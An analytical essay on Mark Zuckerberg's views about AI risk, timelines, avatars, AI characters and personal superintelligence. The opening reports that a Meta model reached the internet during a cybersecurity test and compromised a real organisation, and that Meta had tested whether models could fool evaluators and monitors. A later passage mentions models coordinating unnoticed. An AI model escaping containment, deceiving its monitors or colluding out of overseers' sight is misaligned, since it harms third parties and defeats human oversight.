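This is closer to governing autonomy than anything Zuckerberg could point to in 2023. But Meta left containment, which includes the dangers of a model copying itself or acquiring money and computers, for further research because it thought the available tests were too immature. On 9 July 2026 Meta (2026) rated Muse Spark 1.1 "moderate or lower" for loss of control. Within a month, news emerged that the model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and compromised a real organisation. Osmonbekov reported that Irregular, an outside testing company, had accidentally given it internet access. In a letter to Zuckerberg, Senator Blunt Rochester questioned Meta's containment, its real-time monitoring and its rules for lowering a model's guardrails during tests (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

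The rating may have been correct by Meta's definition, because Meta had mainly tested whether the model could fool its evaluators and monitors. The failure was in containment, the part of the problem that Meta had postponed.

### How soon

Zuckerberg could put existential risk second in 2023 because he thought superintelligence was some way off. He thought general intelligence would need more fundamental advances, and that nobody knew how many. Some people expected it to come from making existing models larger, but he told Fridman that "this doesn't tend to be my view as much".

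When Fridman asked for a year, Zuckerberg called any answer "pure speculation" and described two extremes. One or two more breakthroughs like the recent one might produce something "truly crazy", or the field might follow the more usual pattern, in which excitement gives way to disappointment and the next big idea takes five, 10 or 15 years. He put "very wide error bars" on what would happen next. He guessed that breakthroughs would not arrive every six months, and thought progress might be even slower than that because he is usually too optimistic about them.

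By the spring of 2025 he sounded different. Patel asked him about an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation of models quickly builds a better one. Zuckerberg found the idea "pretty compelling". He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on its models. He still doubted that progress would explode overnight, because a company needs time to get permits, power and chips for a very large data centre.

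He gave an example from Meta's advertising business, where a team had tried to automate experiments on how the system ranks adverts. The engineers already had more good ideas than they could test, because each test needs hundreds of thousands or millions of users. If every test needs a million people and nobody is in two at once, Meta's three and a half billion users allow 3,500 tests at a time. An AI's ideas therefore don't help until they are better than the best human ideas already waiting to be tested.

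In his July 2025 memo, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". He also expected the rest of the decade to shape the future of AI, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*. He wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). He had used nearly the same phrase with Fridman to describe risks a couple of steps ahead. Two years earlier he had refused to name a date, but he now described a decisive period of about five years.

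His coding forecast has held up well. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, whatever the exact share at Meta. The slow extreme he described in 2023 did not happen. In 2025 he was praising reasoning models, which use more computation before answering, and a year later businesses were paying for agents that work unsupervised. His doubt about scaling alone is harder to assess, because companies changed their training methods while enlarging their models.

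### Companies, markets and copies

When Fridman pressed him again for a date, Zuckerberg said that the world already contains things more intelligent than any person. He hoped that Meta, with tens of thousands of staff, made smarter decisions than one individual. He also cited the stock market, where millions of people in effect vote each day on where capital should go. He said society uses such structures productively as long as it builds them in balance with each other, and this gave him hope about AI.

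People do already live alongside organisations they can't match and don't fully understand, but companies are kept in check largely because they are made of people. Employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and a firm that wants a thousand more engineers has to find and train them. Regulators and courts are slow, but they can often keep up because companies are slow too.

An AI system differs on each count. Its owner can copy it as many times as their computers allow, and the copies can work faster than people and without rest. They share the same faults, so a thousand of them may all make a mistake that a thousand employees would have caught. The OpenAI models that helped each other over a message board show that systems can combine in ways their makers don't notice. A balance between such systems could also end quickly if a small lead in AI research lets one company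 improve its models faster than the rest.

Zuckerberg told Fridman that progress may be slower if AI systems learn mostly from people's feedback, because much of their development would then have to happen "in human time". This applies to an assistant that has to learn what someone likes, and it fits his advertising example, but it applies much less to programming, the skill that matters most for an intelligence explosion, because a model can get immediate feedback from automated tests of its code.

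He returned to the idea of balance in his August 2026 essay, this time between individuals and institutions. He wrote that if labs building AI for companies and governments lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals" (quoted by PPC Land). *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that he also rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe.

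Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralised AI, agreed with the goal but, in Shimabukuro's (2026) summary, objected that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system itself. With Muse, for example, each user has an agent, but all the agents run in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Open weights partly address this, but they also put a model's autonomy beyond Meta's control.

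## Avatars, AI characters and many AIs instead of one

For the September 2023 interview, Zuckerberg sat in a conference room while Fridman was in Austin, Texas, and their avatars met in a dark virtual room. Fridman said that he avoids remote interviews because they lose the intimacy of talking in person, but that this one kept it. When Fridman said he was forgetting that Zuckerberg wasn't real, Zuckerberg answered, "Well, I am real." Zuckerberg expected AI systems to have avatars too, and imagined a meeting with some people in the room, others present as holograms, and an AI engineer called Bob.

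### How a codec avatar works

A codec is a program that compresses a signal for sending and rebuilds it on arrival. Zuckerberg explained that Meta had scanned his and Fridman's faces making many expressions and built a computer model of each. During the call, sensors in the headset read the wearer's expression and send a short code for it. Equipment at the other end uses the code and the model to draw the face.

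*Universal Facial Encoding of Codec Avatars from VR Headsets* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that Meta built. The researchers filmed 266 people in a dome with 90 cameras to teach the system what faces look like. The system treats a person's identity and expression separately. A neutral image of the face sets up the decoder, the part that draws the avatar. Each expression then needs only 256 numbers, arranged in a 4 × 4 × 16 grid, plus six for the direction of the eyes. The decoder also takes the viewer's position into account, so the face looks right from the side. Because the expression code is the same for everyone, the system can reproduce one person's smile on another person's avatar.

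Facial expressions are harder to read from inside a headset, because the cameras sit close to the skin at steep angles and see only parts of the face. Bai and colleagues recorded more than 17,000 people in a headset with extra cameras. They then hid 90% of each extra camera's view and trained a model to reconstruct the full view using the ordinary cameras' pictures. This is a form of self-supervised learning, which Zuckerberg had praised in 2022.

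On 32 people who were not in the model's training data, the average error in mouth shape was 2.1 mm, compared with 3.2 mm for Meta's existing face-tracking software. This error is the sum of the errors in the mouth's width and height. Zuckerberg told Fridman that moving an eyebrow by a millimetre really changes an expression, so errors of this size may still be noticeable.

Tong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Privatar*, calculated that sending the full shape and surface of a face 60 times a second would take about 1.25 gigabits per second, while sending the code, which is 256 numbers of 32 bits each, at the same rate takes 0.49 megabits. The saving over ordinary video calls is much smaller, because they also compress their pictures heavily. *A First Look at Immersive Telepresence on Apple Vision Pro* (2024) gives a fairer comparison, although it concerns Apple's avatars. They used less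 than 0.7 megabits per second on FaceTime, while flat video of an avatar on Webex used more than 4. Zuckerberg was therefore probably right that the method needs less bandwidth than video.

The avatars require more computing at the receiving end. Zuckerberg pointed out that he and Fridman were using a headset already on sale. That was true of the sensors, but a workstation with four high-end Nvidia graphics cards rendered the avatars, according to MIXED, a virtual-reality news site. *ESCA* (2025) reports that a codec avatar model ran at only about 25 frames a second on a mobile chip, while smooth virtual reality needed 90. Meta's researchers have since trained smaller models to imitate the large ones. UploadVR reported that one could show three full-body avatars at 72 frames a second on a Quest 3, a headset launched at $500, though with some trade-offs.

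### From a scan lasting hours to a phone

Fridman had travelled to Pittsburgh for his scan, and Zuckerberg said the process took hours. The goal was for people to get an equally good avatar by waving a phone in front of their face for two or three minutes and saying a few sentences. He expected Meta to add such avatars to each of its apps gradually and said people would see many more uses "in the next few years".

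Phone capture was difficult. Meta needed examples of many kinds of faces and hair, and loaded scanning equipment onto trucks to collect them, according to Meta's *The Codec Avatars project is all about defying distance* (2019). An early phone-scan system that UploadVR described couldn't handle glasses or long hair. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, also mentioned mixed lighting as a problem, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Meta Quest has an answer to Apple Vision Pro digital personas*.

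In September 2026 Meta announced Hologram, which is close to the set-up Zuckerberg had described. Heaney (2026) explained in *Hologram* that a user holds up a phone, turns their head, smiles and answers some questions, and Meta's servers produce the avatar within minutes. Meta planned an early US release that autumn, first for WhatsApp video calls from its Ray-Ban Display glasses. A full-body version is due with new VR glasses in spring 2027.

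But the first version of Hologram is not a true codec avatar. On the Ray-Ban glasses, an AI model on Meta's servers turns the wearer's voice into flat video of a talking face. No camera films the wearer, so the other person wouldn't see a silent smile. Zuckerberg had told Fridman that most communication is in people's expressions rather than their words, but this version infers expressions from the voice alone. The version for VR glasses will also use the headset's tracking. Zuckerberg was about right on how convenient the scan would be, but avatars came to Meta's apps later than he predicted, and so far they haven't matched the quality of his own.

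The result can still fool people. When a Meta employee called Heaney from another room, Heaney at first thought he was watching video from the man's phone camera, though he noticed small flaws in his own Hologram. Pero (2026) thought Meta might succeed in challenging Apple's avatars, but the subtitle of his article, *Meta's Unnerving Holograms Might Just Break Your Brain*, called the technology "a little deepfake as a treat". Zuckerberg had worried in 2022 about impersonators with perfect likenesses, and that worry is more pressing now that a voice alone can animate a convincing face.

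### Why he wanted many AIs

In June 2023 Zuckerberg said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenAI and Google were each building "the one singular AI", and that this was probably the biggest difference between their approach and his. He thought people would want many AIs, just as they use different apps for different tasks and rely on different people for different emotional needs. In September he said the same of superintelligence: Meta wanted a world in which many people have AI tools, rather than one with a single superintelligence.

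The comparison with human relationships has limits. People see a doctor about their health and a teacher about their essays partly because nobody has the time or knowledge to do everything. One capable AI might have enough of both, and it can change its manner when asked. Someone may still not want a work assistant to know what they told a counsellor, but an assistant could keep separate memories for work and counselling.

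Zuckerberg's business example is more convincing. A shop wants an AI that "is only gonna sell your products" and won't recommend a competitor's. He said a single AI that answered everyone's questions might not be "aligned with you as a business". The shop and its customer have different interests, so one AI can't fully serve both, however capable it is.

This is a good argument that people will buy many AI products, but it doesn't follow that many companies will control them. A company can make thousands of characters from one model by giving each different instructions, and it can change or withdraw them all at once. If the shop's agent and the customer's agent both run on Meta's models in WhatsApp, Meta sets the rules for both. Zuckerberg's comparison with apps has the same weakness. A phone can hold hundreds of apps from different companies, but Apple could block Meta's features, as he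 had complained.

Zuckerberg said his many-AIs approach fitted well with open source, and open weights do make his claim about power more plausible. A shop that runs its agent on its own computers can alter it and keep using it even if Meta changes the terms, which it couldn't do if the agent existed only inside Meta's apps.

### The characters and AI Studio

Zuckerberg described several products in September 2023. Meta AI was a plain, faceless assistant that people could consult in any chat. Businesses would get agents that could answer questions and take bookings, so that they wouldn't have to pay someone to answer the phone. Characters meant for fun included Jane Austen, Marcus Aurelius and Snoop Dogg as a dungeon master running a text adventure game. AI Studio would later let anyone make a character, much as they make other posts. Zuckerberg said Meta was starting with a variety because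 he didn't know what people would like.

Zuckerberg expected AI versions of real creators, such as podcasters and musicians, to take longer. Fans want more of a creator's time than the creator has, so an AI could talk to them instead. Snoop Dogg played an invented dungeon master, who has no real opinions to misrepresent, but a copy of Fridman would have to know what Fridman knows and avoid saying things he wouldn't want said. Zuckerberg thought drawing the face was easier than keeping the model within the limits a creator sets. Developers can't guarantee that it will stay within them, because they train these models rather than program them line by line.

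Meta opened AI Studio to US users in July 2024, which fitted Zuckerberg's forecast that creator versions would probably start arriving that year. At about the same time, it dropped the celebrity characters, less than a year after their launch, and in January 2025 it deleted the remaining profiles of its own characters after a public backlash. His idea of giving AI systems avatars lasted longer. Meta's Muse agent gained a video avatar in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Meta gives its Muse AI agent video avatars* (2026), and Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) announced voice and expressive avatars in November 2026.

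### Consent and the dead

Zuckerberg's plan for replicas assumed that the person being copied would build the AI or set its limits, and that fans would know they were talking to an AI. He didn't discuss what Meta should do when someone else makes the copy. In August 2025 Reuters found flirtatious chatbots on Meta's apps that imitated Taylor Swift and other celebrities without their permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three. Meta removed about a dozen shortly before Reuters published its report. Anyone who can create a character can also copy a real person, so requiring that person's consent protects them only if the company checks for it.

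Fridman also asked about talking to relatives who have died. Zuckerberg thought reliving some memories might help a grieving person but could become unhealthy. He said Meta would need to study this because he wasn't an expert. He pointed to Facebook's existing rules, which let families keep parts of a dead person's profile but not read their private messages.

Those rules would be hard to apply to a replica. Private messages are among the best records of how someone spoke to the people they loved, so a convincing copy would probably need them. But a model trained on the messages might reveal them to the family, which Facebook's rule is meant to prevent. Zuckerberg didn't address this and soon turned to AI versions of people "not after you die, but while you're here".

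### Companions and children

In June 2023, Fridman asked whether people would soon have AI friends on social networks. "I think we'll get to that," Zuckerberg said. As evidence of demand, he mentioned Replika, a companion app, and Xiaoice, a simpler Microsoft chatbot that many users in China had become attached to. He said most people probably have fewer friends than they would like. He also imagined AI mentors, life coaches and a patient tutor to teach his young daughters to code. But he said Meta's main aim was still to help people connect with each other.

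When Fridman passed on a listener's worry that people would lose their social skills, Zuckerberg said the effects would be "mostly good". He said babies cry because they can't explain what they want and adults get frustrated for similar reasons, so tools that help people express themselves should be welcome. This is a fair defence of an AI that helps someone write a kinder email, because another person receives it. It barely applies to an AI companion, which may take up time the user would otherwise have spent with people. In 2025 he told Patel that he thought AI friends probably wouldn't replace real ones, which may be true for many adults but is harder to assume for a lonely teenager.

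Child safety soon became the most serious problem for these products. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots, some of them using celebrities' voices, had held sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured but added restrictions. That August, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document whose rules had allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said those passages were mistaken and removed them. Senator Hawley, who had questioned Zuckerberg about the first Llama, opened an investigation.

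Meta then said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in October it announced new parental controls. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready.

The document also suggests that the characters had limited independence. Its rules covered Meta AI as well as the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so a single bad decision at Meta could affect all of them.

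### Personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg's July 2025 memo, *Personal Superintelligence*, develops the same view. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work", after which people would live on a dole. Meta, he wrote, would instead give everyone a superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals, create things and be better friends. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and to use AI glasses as their main computers. Meta still uses the phrase, and its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) presents that model as a step towards personal superintelligence.

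Zuckerberg draws too sharp a contrast with the rest of the industry. The business agent he described to Fridman was useful partly because a shop wouldn't need someone to answer the phone, so it would help the shopkeeper but might cause someone else to lose a job.

In 2023 Zuckerberg said each person would want many AIs for different needs, but the memo describes one AI for each person that "knows us deeply". There would still be billions of AIs, but each user would depend much more on a single system and on the company that runs it. TechRepublic questioned whether Meta was the right company for this, given its poor reputation on privacy and security.

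Zuckerberg's own argument about businesses strengthens this objection. He said a shop needs an AI that works only for the shop, because a general one might favour a competitor. By the same reasoning, a person needs an AI that works only for them. Meta earns nearly all its money from businesses that pay to reach its users, and gains when people spend more time in its apps. A personal AI that served only its user would sometimes tell them to ignore an advert, buy nothing or close Instagram, and the memo gives no reason to expect Meta to build one.
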